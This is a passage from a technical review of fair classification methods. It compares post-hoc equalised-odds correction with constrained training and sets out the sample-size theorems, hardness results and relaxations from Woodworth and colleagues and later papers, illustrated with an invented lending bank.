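The two failures among the large gaps were both random forests, and in both, racial groups with fewer than 30 test records had a large influence on the measured gap. Narla also found that the software mistakenly chose its cut-offs using the same records that had trained the model. A random forest fits those records almost perfectly, so its scores look far more reliable on them than on new people. In a test on student grades that equalised approval rates instead of error rates, choosing the cut-offs this way increased the gap from 0.235 to 0.363. Choosing them on held-out records reduced the gap to 0.007. Careful researchers therefore set data aside for the correction. *Fair Classification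 by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025), for instance, uses 30% of the data to train the model, 35% to fit the correction and 35% to test it.

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared different kinds of intervention on models trained on synthetic records with noise added to protect privacy. Methods that change a model's outputs, including the equalised-odds correction, were the most reliable and gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness, probably because they use whatever signal survives in the predictions and do not have to alter noisy training data. Narla did not compare correction with constrained training.

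There is little evidence comparing the two approaches on images. *FAIR-SIGHT* (2025) tested a method that adjusts the outputs of a finished image classifier on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. It reached 91.8% accuracy with an equalised-odds gap of 0.065, while the better of two training-time methods reached 91.1% with a gap of 0.067. The difference between the gaps is too small to rank the methods, and the adjustment left the two groups' true positive rates slightly further apart than in the original model (6.5 percentage points compared with 6.0). The method is also more elaborate than the correction of Hardt and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues tested both approaches on CelebA too, but compared each only with other methods of the same kind. They proved that both of their methods approach the same optimal trade-off as the amount of data grows. When they combined the two on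 two tabular datasets, the results usually fell between those of the methods used separately.

For text, the best evidence favours constrained training. In *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), a team at Google DeepMind studied toxic-comment classifiers built on the language model PaLM 2. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal representation of each comment flagged harmless comments about Muslims 2.24 times as often as harmless comments about Christians. Adding a penalty for this difference during training gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than adjusting the finished classifier. Asking the language model to be fair did not help much. These results do not directly contradict Cruz and Hardt, because the team aimed only for equal false positive rates and used a correction without access to the group label. Training with the penalty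 also requires the model's internal representations, which companies that sell access to their models often keep private.

*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) tests a method that doesn't need that access. The method asks a language model to predict both the outcome and the person's group, then trains a small fair classifier on its answers. With fewer than about 1,000 training examples from a census income dataset, this beat the same fairness methods applied to the original table or to the model's internal representations. With more data, its performance levelled off and the other two approaches overtook it. The cause is similar to the one in Example 2. Four numbers summarise each person, and if the language model's predictions are imperfect, as Xian and colleagues expect in practice, those numbers omit information that a fairer and more accurate rule could have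 used.

### Which to choose

Correction is the sensible first choice for tabular data if the organisation has a probability score, can lawfully use each person's group label, and has enough held-out cases to estimate the four error rates. It takes little effort to try, and if accuracy falls sharply, the score may be missing something. The next check is how well the score ranks people within each group, because if it ranks men at random, the corrected classifier can't be useful for men or women.

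Constrained training is easier to justify when the organisation can't use group labels for individual decisions. It also suits very simple models, such as a scorecard with a handful of features, because the few features in the best unconstrained scorecard may be proxies for the group label. For text, constrained training is worthwhile if the organisation has access to the model's internal representations and plenty of labelled data, although only a few experiments support this.

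Where both approaches are possible, Cruz and Hardt's comparison works just as well inside a single organisation. A bank can train an ordinary model and a constrained one, correct both to the largest error-rate gap it is willing to accept, and keep whichever makes fewer mistakes on new data. Woodworth and colleagues' two-step procedure also corrects a model that has already gone through constrained training. They add the correction because constrained training can leave a larger gap on new data when the hypothesis class is richer.

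## The two-step training procedure and its guarantees

Constrained training chooses a rule partly by its error-rate gap in the sample. In a rich hypothesis class, some rules will have a small gap in the sample by luck and a larger one in the population. Woodworth and colleagues address this by training on half of the data and correcting the result on the other half.

The bank starts with n past cases and splits them at random into two equal sets.

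1. On the first set, the bank considers every rule in the hypothesis class whose error-rate gap is below a tolerance α₁, and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes. Call this rule Ŷ.
2. On the second set, it applies post-hoc correction to Ŷ. It chooses the four approval probabilities, one for each combination of Ŷ and group, that give the fewest expected mistakes while keeping the gap below a second tolerance α₂.

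The bank chose Ŷ because its gap on the first set was small, so correcting Ŷ on that set would achieve little. The bank did not use the second set to choose Ŷ, so that set gives unbiased estimates of the four error rates.

Ŷ uses only an applicant's features, but the correction also uses the applicant's group, so the final classifier needs group labels at decision time. The labels in both sets must also be correct, although later researchers adapted the procedure to labels randomised for privacy. The theory assumes that the bank can find the best rule in step 1, but doing so is computationally infeasible for almost any interesting class of rules.

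### Setting the tolerances

The first tolerance should be just large enough that sampling error is unlikely to exclude a rule whose true error rates are equal. Woodworth and colleagues use

α₁ = 2 √( 2 log(64/δ) / (n min P_ya) )

The first tolerance is the bound from Lemma 2, applied to n/2 cases and a quarter of the allowed failure probability. A tighter tolerance might exclude the rule the bank is looking for, while a looser one leaves a larger gap for step 2 to remove, which reduces accuracy. The second tolerance is of the same order, and loosening it leaves a larger gap in the final classifier.

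With 100,000 cases, δ = 0.05 and a smallest cell containing 5% of applicants, α₁ is about 0.11. This is very cautious, because each half of the data has about 2,500 people in that cell, enough to estimate their approval rate with a standard error of at most one percentage point. The paper treats both tolerances as tunable, and a bank could reasonably try smaller ones.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

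Let Y* be the most accurate rule in the class that satisfies equalised odds exactly, and let Ỹ be the classifier that comes out of step 2. Theorem 1 requires n to be at least a constant multiple of log(1/δ)/min P_ya. With probability at least 1 − δ, both of these bounds then hold:

error(Ỹ) ≤ error(Y*) + C₁ √( (VC + log(1/δ)) / (n min P_ya) )

gap(Ỹ) ≤ C₂ √( log(1/δ) / (n min P_ya) )

VC is the VC dimension of the class, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that the paper does not calculate. Suppose the bank wants an error rate within ε of Y*'s and a gap of at most α. Up to a constant factor, and leaving out δ, it needs

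n = (VC/ε² + 1/α²) / min P_ya

The term 1/α², divided by min P_ya, matches the sample size for testing in Lemma 1. It doesn't involve the VC dimension, so controlling the gap of a classifier trained from a rich class takes the same order of data as testing a single finished classifier. The term VC/ε² is the usual sample size for learning an accurate rule from a rich class. It is also divided by min P_ya, which ordinary learning doesn't require, because the correction turns some of the gap left by step 1 into mistakes.

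The guarantee is weak when Y* is inaccurate. Woodworth and colleagues note that for many populations and hypothesis classes, the only non-random rules with exactly equal error rates are constant ones. In those cases, Theorem 1 guarantees little more than the accuracy of approving everyone or refusing everyone. If the class contains a much better rule with a small gap g, the bank can add g to the first tolerance. By the same proof, the final error rate then exceeds that rule's by at most g plus the sampling terms.

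### Why the correction costs little

Correction did badly in Example 1 because the original classifier had a gap of 1. Lemma 4 shows that correction is much safer when the gap is small. If a classifier has a gap of α, some correction removes the gap completely and raises the error rate by at most α.

The proof adjusts the classifier so that both groups have the higher of their two false positive rates and the lower of their two true positive rates. A bank can always do this by randomising some decisions. The adjustment raises each false positive rate by at most α and lowers each true positive rate by at most α. The overall error rate is an average of the false positive and false negative rates, weighted by the cell shares, so it also rises by at most α.

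The published proof assumes true positive rates of at least one half and false positive rates of at most one half, but the result holds without this assumption. The construction fails only if the lower true positive rate is below the higher false positive rate. In that case, the bank can ignore the classifier and approve everybody with the same probability, chosen between those two rates, which also raises the error by at most α.

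For the invented bank with a gap of 0.20, the worse true positive rate is 0.60 and the worse false positive rate is 0.20. Giving both groups these rates raises mistakes from 230 to 320 per thousand. This increase of nine percentage points is below the lemma's limit of 20. The best correction raises mistakes by only seven points.

The proof of Theorem 1 combines this with Lemma 3, which describes the classifier after step 1. Because of the tolerance, Y* is very likely to meet the gap limit on the first set. Ŷ makes the fewest mistakes among the rules that meet it, so it makes no more training mistakes than Y*. Standard VC bounds then limit what can go wrong on new cases. The error rate of Ŷ exceeds that of Y* by at most a constant times √((VC + log(1/δ))/n), and its gap is at most

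α₁ + C √( (VC + log(1/δ)) / (n min P_ya) )

(The main text of the paper omits min P_ya from this bound, but the version proved in the appendix includes it.)

By Lemma 4, removing this gap lowers accuracy by at most the same amount, which is how min P_ya enters the error bound. The bank must estimate the right correction from the second set, but this adds little error. Every possible correction is a random mixture of just 16 rules, each giving a fixed yes or no to each of the four pools of applicants. With so few rules, the sample gap is close to the true gap for all of them at once, however complicated Ŷ is.

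### The gap that constrained training leaves

Theorem 2 constructs a case where constrained training fails, which proves that a richer class can leave a larger gap. Lemma 3 doesn't prove this because it is only an upper bound.

Suppose women who would repay are the smallest cell, with 5% of applicants. The bank has a million yes-or-no features, and each rule in the class approves everyone who has one particular feature. The first feature is wrong with probability g for every applicant, so its rule satisfies equalised odds. Each of the other features is wrong with probability g for women who would repay and always right for everyone else. The other rules have a gap of g but make far fewer mistakes overall.

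With 10,000 training cases, about 500 are women who would repay. If g is 1.8%, each unfair rule has about a one in 10,000 chance of making no mistakes in the sample. About a hundred of the million rules will therefore look perfect. A rule with no mistakes also has no gap in the sample, so no tolerance can exclude it, and training picks one of these rules instead of the fair one. In general, with probability at least one half, the rule that training picks has a gap of at least

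3 log((|H| − 1)/5) / (4n min P_ya)

where |H| is the number of rules and n here counts only the cases used in training.

Woodworth and colleagues take this as a sign that Lemma 3 depends correctly on the class, the sample size and the smallest cell. But the lower bound is proportional to log|H|/n and the upper bound to √(VC/n), so quadrupling the data divides the lower bound by four and the upper bound by only two. In the example, log|H|/(n min P_ya) is about 0.028 and its square root is about 0.17, so, ignoring constants, the theory allows any gap from about 3 to 17 percentage points. Theorem 2 proves that the richness of the class matters, but not that its effect is as large as Lemma 3 allows.

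A variation on the example, not included in the paper, shows that the conclusion is still correct. Suppose that each of the million rules refuses every defaulter and approves 60% of the men and 50% of the women who would repay, with each rule choosing people independently of the others. The class also contains the rule "refuse everyone", which is the only exactly fair rule, since every other rule has a true gap of 0.10. With 500 women who would repay, the standard error of their approval rate is about 2.2 percentage points, so a rule will seem fair only if sampling error shifts that rate by about 4.5 standard errors. This will happen by chance for roughly five rules in a million, and more will fall within any reasonable tolerance. Training picks one of these rules, because refusing everyone makes more than twice as many mistakes. The largest gap that can go undetected by chance in this way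 grows as √(log|H|/(n min P_ya)), which matches Lemma 3.

The paper claims that the two-step procedure as a whole is optimal up to constant factors, but the evidence is better for the gap than for the error rate. Controlling the gap takes the same order of data as detecting one, and it would be surprising if a useful classifier could be learned with less. This is not a proof, because approving everyone guarantees a gap of zero without any data. A proper lower bound would have to require accuracy as well. The paper proves no lower bound for the error rate.

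### How much data each method needs

A rule that compares a weighted sum of 99 features with an adjustable cut-off has a VC dimension of 100. Suppose again that the smallest cell contains 5% of applicants. By Lemma 3, constrained training alone needs about VC/ε² cases for accuracy and VC/(α² min P_ya) for the gap, so it needs whichever is larger. Theorem 1 gives the requirement for both steps together. Setting all the constants to 1 gives these figures, which are useful for comparing the methods but not for planning:

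| Excess error ε | Gap α | Constrained training alone | Two-step procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 800,000 | 808,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 5,000,000 | 850,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 20,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 |

The second step is useful when the bank wants a gap much smaller than its tolerance for extra mistakes. It saves nothing if the two targets are equal. It seems to do harm in the last row because Theorem 1 assumes a tight second tolerance, and removing almost all of the gap reduces accuracy. A bank that can accept a gap of 0.05 should set α₂ to about 0.05. The correction then leaves Ŷ unchanged if it already meets that limit on the second set.

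### Fairness overfitting in practice

A model overfits when it performs better on its training data than on new data. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with gaps between groups. The study trained neural networks on the COMPAS data, with gender as the protected attribute, using ordinary training and three methods that penalise unfairness. All four produced larger gaps on new people than in training, especially with few training cases. Some of the penalties slightly reduced the difference between training and new data, but others increased it, in some cases to twice its size under ordinary training.

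VC bounds can't explain such differences, because they depend only on the class of models and not on how a method chooses among them. Laakom and colleagues instead use mutual information, a measure of how much the trained model reveals about its training data. Their simplest result concerns equal approval rates. If I is the mutual information between the model and the training features and group labels, and the groups have n₀ and n₁ members, the gap on new data exceeds the training gap on average by at most

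√( (n/2) · E[ (1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))² ] · I )

The outcomes do not appear in this bound, because approval rates don't depend on them. Unequal group sizes make the bound larger. With 1,000 people and the same mutual information, it is about 2.7 times as large for groups of 900 and 100 as for two groups of 500. The paper also derives a separate bound for equalised odds, and versions that are easier to calculate for large networks. All of these bound the average amount of overfitting, so unlike Theorem 1 they don't limit how often a bank will overfit much more than average.

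The 2017 correction relies on a special property of equalised odds, that a bank can always satisfy it by adjusting a few probabilities. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) extends the remedy of using separate data to any constraint that can be written as an average over the population. Its algorithm adjusts the model on a training set to reduce the model's errors plus a penalty for each constraint it breaks. It then adjusts the size of each penalty according to how badly the model breaks that constraint on a separate validation set, and repeats the two steps. The final classifier chooses at random among the models found during training. Because the penalties apply only during training, the classifier doesn't need group labels to make decisions.

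With m constraints, the algorithm chooses only m + 1 weights on the validation set, however many parameters the model has. The gap between the classifier's constraint violations on validation data and on new data is therefore of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on the model's complexity. Complexity still affects whether the algorithm can meet the constraints on the validation set. The proof that it nearly meets them assumes that there is enough training data for the model class and that some model satisfies every constraint by a margin.

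Cotter and colleagues tested simplified versions of the algorithm, which lack these guarantees, on an artificial problem designed to cause overfitting. The classifier had to recognise at least 97% of positive cases. Classifiers trained with separate sets consistently came closer to this target on new data than those trained with all the data for both purposes, but they were slightly less accurate. The benefit was greatest for a neural network with 100 hidden units and smallest for a linear model, as the theory predicts.

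### The cost of deciding without group labels

A bank that can't use an applicant's group at decision time can't apply the second step of the 2017 procedure. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, worked out how much this can reduce accuracy. They mainly study equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates.

Their method also uses two sets of data. On the first, the bank estimates each applicant's probability of repaying, η, and a score φ that is positive for one group and negative for the other. If the bank can't use group labels for its decisions, φ comes from a prediction of the applicant's group and is close to zero when the features say little about it. The bank approves an applicant if

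2η − 1 > λφ

With λ = 0, this approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay. Other values raise the cut-off for one group and lower it for the other. The bank uses the second set only to choose λ, taking the smallest adjustment that brings the sample gap below α minus a safety margin. The true gap is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, for any population, provided α is not too small for the amount of data. This is more convenient than Theorem 1, which involves a constant the bank doesn't know.

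The published safety margin, however, is far too large to use, because for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 it would require about 57 million repayers in each group. Hou and Zhang say they did not look for the smallest margin, and they use a much smaller one in their simulations. In one simulation without group labels at decision time, they used 1,000 cases to train the model and 1,000 to choose λ. With a limit of 0.08, the gap averaged 0.043 over 100 repetitions and was below 0.091 in 95% of them. An earlier method without a safety margin had an average gap of 0.097 and a 95th percentile of 0.202. The extra protection raised the error rate from 27.2% to 31.2%.

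The effect of using group labels depends on the size of λ in the best possible classifier. λ is the rate at which the lowest achievable error rate rises as the bank tightens the limit on the gap. It is at most 1 with group labels, but can be as large as 1/α without them, or 20 for a limit of 0.05. A one-point safety margin would therefore reduce accuracy by at most about one percentage point with labels, but by up to 20 without them. The loss can be larger without labels because the bank can then favour a group only through features that help predict membership. If those features are weak predictors, it has to change many decisions to move the gap slightly. Errors in predicting the group add to the loss.

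Hou and Zhang prove lower bounds showing that no method can avoid these losses in the worst case, and that their own method is optimal up to logarithmic factors. If the limit on the gap is too strict for the available data, then for some populations every method that reliably meets it is much less accurate than the best fair classifier. These results don't settle whether the 2017 error bound is optimal. Hou and Zhang assume that repayers in each group make up at least a fixed share of the population, so their results don't show how accuracy changes as that share becomes very small. The results also apply to smooth probability functions rather than hypothesis classes with a given VC dimension.

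### Changing the training data instead

In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) study a different remedy, adding artificial cases until all four group-outcome cells are the same size. More real data might not help, because a single rule fitted to everyone mostly fits the larger cells, even with unlimited data. Under their assumptions, unequal group sizes alone create a gap in true positive rates that grows at least in proportion to how far the larger group's share exceeds one half.

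With balanced artificial data, the gap approaches that of a classifier trained on a perfectly balanced population. Apart from errors in the artificial data, the difference between the two gaps shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n, and Ma and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate for every population they consider. But the classifier trained on the balanced population may still have a gap, so balancing doesn't guarantee equalised odds. Exact balance can also reduce accuracy more than necessary. The researchers therefore also propose choosing how many cases to add to each cell by cross-validation on real data, subject to a limit on lost accuracy. As in the 2017 correction, controlling the gap requires choosing only a few numbers.

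Zhang and colleagues extend the theory of post-hoc correction to more than two outcomes and groups. The required sample size grows with the number of outcomes and the number of groups. They divide the loss of accuracy into errors from the underlying model, errors in the estimated population statistics and ordinary sampling error, so more data for the correction can't make up for a poor model.

### When cases arrive one at a time

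All of these guarantees assume that cases are independent draws from one population. *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* (Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2018) shows that equalised odds can be unattainable without this assumption, even when the learner only has to combine rules that each satisfy it. One example has two groups and two rules. The first rule refuses everyone, and the second is wrong about a quarter of the time in both groups. In the first half of the sequence of cases, everyone in group B would default, while half of group A would repay. Refusing everyone is then very slightly more accurate than the second rule, so an accurate learner mostly does that. In the second half, everyone in group B would repay, and the learner has to switch to the second rule. Group B's repayers all arrive after the switch, so the learner wrongly refuses about a quarter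 of them. Half of group A's repayers arrive before it, so the learner wrongly refuses about five eighths of them, a gap of 3/8. Any learner that ignores group membership and performs nearly as well as the better rule has this problem. Using group labels does not solve it in general, since a similar example works when the groups are unequal in size. The paper also shows that a weaker goal, the same overall error rate in each group, is achievable if every rule already meets it. The learner can do this by running a separate copy of the standard multiplicative weights algorithm for each group.

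## Computational limits and workable substitutes

Theorem 1 assumes that the bank can carry out the first step of the two-step procedure, but for most hypothesis classes no known method does this in a reasonable time. Linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off, are hard to optimize even without a fairness constraint. The number of mistakes changes in jumps as the weights change, so there is no slope to guide the search, and the number of rules to check grows exponentially with the number of features.

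Ordinary training avoids this problem by minimising a convex substitute. If Y is 1 for repayers and −1 for defaulters, and R is the score, an applicant's hinge loss is max(0, 1 − YR). The loss is zero when the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. When the score is on the wrong side, the loss is at least 1 and grows with the score's distance from zero. The average hinge loss is a convex function of the weights, so every local minimum is a global minimum and standard software can find the best linear score quickly.

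Woodworth and colleagues asked whether the same substitute works with equalised odds. For a score, equalised odds requires the error rates to match at every cut-off, and only rather special populations have a non-constant linear score that does this. They therefore imposed the criterion only on the sign of the score, which is the bank's decision. Even this version is intractable. Let L* be the hinge loss of the best linear score whose decisions satisfy equalised odds. Theorem 3 shows that, if ε and α are both below 1/8, any method that returns a predictor with a hinge loss of at most L* + ε and an error-rate gap of at most α takes exponential time in the worst case, assuming that refuting random K-XOR formulas is hard.

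A K-XOR formula is a list of equations, each of which fixes whether the sum of K yes-or-no variables is odd or even. In a long random list, no choice of values satisfies much more than half of the equations. The assumption, which nobody has proved, is that no fast algorithm can reliably distinguish such a list from one where some choice satisfies almost all of its equations. The published proof is also slightly weaker than the theorem as worded, because it shows only that the running time grows faster than any polynomial in the number of features.

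### How a fairness constraint makes training hard

Suppose an unknown linear rule predicts repayment with 5% error in some population. Amit Daniely had already proved, under the K-XOR assumption, that no fast algorithm can do noticeably better than a coin toss on every population of this kind, even if it can return a nonlinear predictor. The proof of Theorem 3 builds a lending problem that contains this one.

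One applicant in sixteen is a woman from the hard population. The rest are men, whose files contain a single feature that is +1 or −1 for men and zero for women. The proof sets the men's outcomes so that this feature predicts them exactly as well as the hidden rule predicts the women's. If the hidden rule approves 95% of the women who would repay and 5% of those who would default, then the feature is +1 for 95% of the men who would repay and 5% of those who would default.

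Approving the men with +1 and applying the hidden rule to the women satisfies equalised odds exactly, and a single linear formula can do both. With suitably scaled scores, its hinge loss is at most 2 × (15/16) × 0.05 + 2 × (1/16), or about 0.22. An algorithm that met the requirements of Theorem 3 would have to come within 1/8 of this. Because men dominate the average, it would have to classify the men fairly accurately, and because its gap is at most 1/8, it would then have to classify the women fairly accurately too. Its error rate for women would be at most

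(15/16) × 0.05 + 47/128 ≈ 0.41

This is noticeably better than a coin toss, so by Daniely's result the algorithm can't be fast. (Setting the men's outcomes requires the hidden rule's error rates, but the proof gets by with trying a grid of rough values.)

Without the constraint, learning on the same population would be easy. The trained classifier would fit the men and do badly on the women, which adds little to the overall error because women are only a sixteenth of the applicants. The limit of 1/8 can also be relaxed. With fewer women and a more accurate hidden rule, the argument holds whenever ε + α < 1/2.

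Real loan applicants may differ greatly from this population, so training may still succeed on a bank's data. However, Theorem 3 rules out a fast method that is guaranteed to work for every population. Practical methods therefore either use a weaker criterion or lack this guarantee.

### Equalised correlations

Woodworth and colleagues weaken the criterion. A score R satisfies their condition, equalised correlations, when

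σ_RA σ_Y² = σ_RY σ_YA

Here σ_RA is the covariance between score and group, σ_RY and σ_YA are the covariances of the outcome with score and group, and σ_Y² is the variance of the outcome. After dividing both sides by σ_Y², the right side is the covariance that score and group would have if they were related only through the outcome. The condition requires σ_RA to equal this value.

For a linear score R = w₁X + w₂A, the condition becomes

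(w₁σ_XA + w₂σ_A²) σ_Y² = (w₁σ_YX + w₂σ_YA) σ_YA

This equation is linear in the weights, and it remains a single equation however many features X contains. Minimising a convex loss subject to one linear equation is routine.

An example is the population in which correction failed so badly, where sex and savings are the only information. With every variable coded as ±1 (A = 1 for women and X = 1 for applicants with savings), all the averages are zero, all the variances are 1, and the covariances are σ_YA = 0.8, σ_YX = 0.6 and σ_XA = 0.48. The linear score with the smallest squared loss is about 0.28X + 0.67A. For a score w₁X + w₂A, the fairness condition is 0.48w₁ + w₂ = 0.8(0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂), which simplifies to 0.36w₂ = 0. Sex must get no weight, so the best remaining score is 0.6X.

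The bank doesn't have to retrain to get this score. Let R̂ be the best unconstrained linear score and R* the best one that satisfies equalised correlations, both for the squared loss. By Theorem 5,

R* = R̂ − c (A − R̂ σ_YA/σ_Y²)

where the correction coefficient c depends only on variances and covariances of R̂, A and Y:

c = (σ_YA − σ_R̂Y σ_YA/σ_Y²) / (σ_A² − 2σ_YA²/σ_Y² + σ_R̂Y σ_YA²/σ_Y⁴)

In the example σ_R̂Y is about 0.70, which makes c about 1.42. The corrected score is then about 2.14R̂ − 1.42A, and the two contributions from sex cancel:

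| | Unconstrained score R̂ | Corrected score R* |
|---|---|---|
| Women with savings | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Women without savings | 0.38 | −0.6 |
| Men with savings | −0.38 | 0.6 |
| Men without savings | −0.95 | −0.6 |

If the bank approves everyone with a positive score, it approves every woman and no man under the original score. This is the same decision rule as in the failed correction, where the bank had kept only the yes or no and ended up with an error rate of 50%. But the score still contains the information about savings, which the linear correction can recover. Using the corrected score, the bank approves exactly the applicants with savings, with an error rate of 20% and no gap.

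Theorem 5 holds for any distribution because of a property of the least-squares solution. The way to restore the fairness condition with the smallest increase in squared error is to move the weights in one particular direction, which changes the score only by a multiple of A − R̂σ_YA/σ_Y². The bank can compute that quantity without using the features again. But the theorem requires R̂ to be the best linear score. If a limit on the weights has removed savings from the score, as in the second example where correction failed, this correction can't restore them. The correction also generally needs each applicant's group label at the time of decision.

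### What the weaker condition can miss

Theorem 4 shows that if X, A and Y are jointly Gaussian, the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalised odds (in squared loss) is linear, and a linear predictor satisfies equalised odds exactly when it satisfies equalised correlations. Equalised correlations requires σ_RA − σ_RYσ_YA/σ_Y² to be zero. For jointly Gaussian variables, this quantity is the covariance between score and group among people with the same outcome, and zero covariance implies independence. Sex, race and repayment are not Gaussian, so the theorem is closer to the case of a bank that predicts income and wants its errors to be unrelated to age.

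For yes/no groups and outcomes, equalised correlations is much weaker than equalised odds. It requires only that the difference between women's and men's average scores among repayers and the same difference among defaulters have a weighted sum of zero, so the two can cancel. Suppose all four group-outcome cells are the same size and every man scores −0.1, while women who would repay score 0.9 and women who would default score −1.1. The differences are 1 and −1, so the condition holds exactly. A bank that approves positive scores would approve every creditworthy woman and no creditworthy man, a gap of 1.

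Woodworth and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, zero covariance between score and group within each outcome, which would exclude this case, but they do not develop it. They call the relaxation a first step and hope others will suggest better relaxations.

### Training as a game

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) object in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* that such relaxations guarantee fairness only under strong assumptions about the data. Their method keeps equalised odds and treats training as a game between two parts of an algorithm, a learner and an auditor. The learner proposes a classifier. For each outcome, the auditor compares each group's approval rate with the overall rate and raises a penalty wherever the difference exceeds a tolerance. The learner then retrains with the new penalties.

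The learner needs no fairness rule of its own, because the penalties only change how much each mistake counts. At the invented bank from the start, 80% of men who would repay get a loan, compared with 60% of women who would repay and 73% of both groups together. Suppose the auditor sets a penalty of 0.1 on the women's shortfall. The formula of Agarwal and colleagues then adds 0.1/0.2 − 0.1/0.6, or 0.33, to the weight of wrongly refusing a woman, where 0.2 is the share of applicants who are women and would repay and 0.6 is the share who would repay. It subtracts 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, from the weight of wrongly refusing a man. In the next round, wrongly refusing a woman counts as 1.33 mistakes and wrongly refusing a man as 0.83. If the penalty rises above 0.6, the weight for men becomes negative. Refusing creditworthy men then scores better than approving them, so the learner in effect trains on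 reversed outcomes for those men.

The auditor increases each penalty exponentially with the accumulated violation, subject to a cap B on the total. The final classifier picks one of the learner's proposals at random for each applicant. Randomising makes the error rate and all the cell rates linear in the probabilities of the proposals, which is why the game has a stable solution. For two groups, at most 16B² ln(9)/ν² rounds bring both players within ν of that solution. Apart from sampling error, the final error rate is then within 2ν of the best achievable, and each constraint holds to within (1 + 2ν)/B. With B = 20 and ν = 0.01, the bound is about 140 million rounds, but the algorithm measures its own progress and can stop far sooner.

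These results do not contradict Theorem 3, because the method assumes a solver that finds the best classifier for any set of weights. Daniely proved that this problem is hard for linear rules. The learner faces it from the first round, when the penalties on the women's and men's rates are still balanced and the task is the ordinary one of making the fewest mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues proved that a fairness constraint adds little difficulty once weighted classification is solved. Woodworth and colleagues had already reached a compatible conclusion, that learning with equalised odds is essentially as hard as learning the best yes/no classifier without it.

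In practice the learner is logistic regression, which minimises a convex loss, or gradient boosting, which builds trees greedily, and either may miss the best classifier. The guarantee then no longer holds, but the auditor measures the actual error rates, so any remaining gap will show up. Lost accuracy is harder to notice. On the population from the hardness proof, a fast learner would find no useful classifier for the women, and the error rates could be equalised only by making predictions for the men almost useless too.

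Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets of about 8,000 to 60,000 people each. Within statistical uncertainty, it matched or beat post-hoc correction and two methods that alter the training data. Post-hoc correction left gaps between groups that were indistinguishable from zero, but it sometimes made more mistakes. Cruz and Hardt later criticised this kind of comparison as unfair to post-hoc correction.

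A simpler version works for two groups, because equalised odds then leaves only two cost adjustments to choose, one for repayers and one for defaulters. The bank can try a grid of values and keep the single classifier it likes best. This avoids random decisions, but four groups would need a six-dimensional grid, which takes too much computation. The game also doesn't cover predictive parity (equal repayment rates among approved applicants), as *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) points out, because who is approved depends on the classifier itself.

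### When a relaxed constraint holds and the gap remains

Many training methods use a relaxed constraint instead of a game, because it is simpler and faster. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015), an influential example, adds a constraint on unfairness at the decision boundary to logistic regression and support vector machines. The constraint limits the covariance between group membership and the score, which amounts to limiting the difference between the groups' average scores. In the paper's experiments on real data, this gave fine control over fairness, often with a small loss of accuracy.

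Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, showed that a classifier can satisfy such a constraint perfectly and still be very unfair. They studied equal approval rates and equal true positive rates, and identified two causes. One is that adding the same number to every score leaves the constraint unchanged but can move many people in one group across the cut-off and few in the other. Equalised correlations has the same weakness, because adding a constant to the scores doesn't change their covariances.

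The second cause is that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by changing a few scores. For example, a model might approve 80 of 100 men who would repay and 60 of 100 women who would repay, giving each approved applicant a score of 1 and each refused applicant −1. The men's average score is then 0.6 and the women's is 0.2. Raising one approved woman's score from 1 to 41 makes the averages equal, but the true positive rates still differ by 20 percentage points.

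Lohaus and colleagues observed this kind of failure on census income data with a flexible kernel model. Tightening the fairness limit had no effect on the actual gap unless they strongly restricted the model's complexity. They conclude that linear relaxations mainly suit simple classifiers. Equalised correlations is therefore more defensible for plain linear scores than for the kernel versions that Woodworth and colleagues also had in mind. An alternative relaxation with a formal guarantee did no better. On a small artificial dataset, its constraints contradicted each other at any symmetric limit up to 1.13, even though a difference between two rates can't exceed 1.

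One defence of relaxations is that the model's settings can be chosen by the gap measured on held-out data. Lohaus and colleagues found that this tends to make the relaxed methods fairer, but they object that it is then unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings caused the improvement. This matters for research on relaxations, but it matters less to a bank that needs a fair classifier.

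Their own remedy, SearchFair, also relies on the actual gap. It minimises the training loss plus λ times a convex approximation of the signed gap. Under mild technical conditions, the true gap changes continuously with λ. If the classifier favours men at one value of λ and women at another, it must favour neither at some value in between, which the algorithm finds by repeatedly halving the interval. On six datasets, SearchFair always came very close to a zero gap. Among the trained competitors, only a non-convex method by Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan matched it.

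Theorem 3 does not apply to SearchFair because SearchFair does not guarantee accuracy. When it equalised approval rates on the census income data, it came close to giving everyone the same answer, as did every other method that achieved a small gap. SearchFair also adjusts only one number, λ, to close one gap. Equalised odds requires closing two gaps, and a λ that equalises true positive rates may not equalise false positive rates.

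### Closer approximations and practice in 2025

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, also attribute the problem to scores far from the cut-off and propose replacing the score in the constraint with a bounded function of it. One such function, a steep S-shaped curve, is close to 0 for almost everyone the model refuses and close to 1 for almost everyone it approves. Raising the one woman's score from 1 to 41 would then barely change the women's average, so the constraint would still detect the gap.

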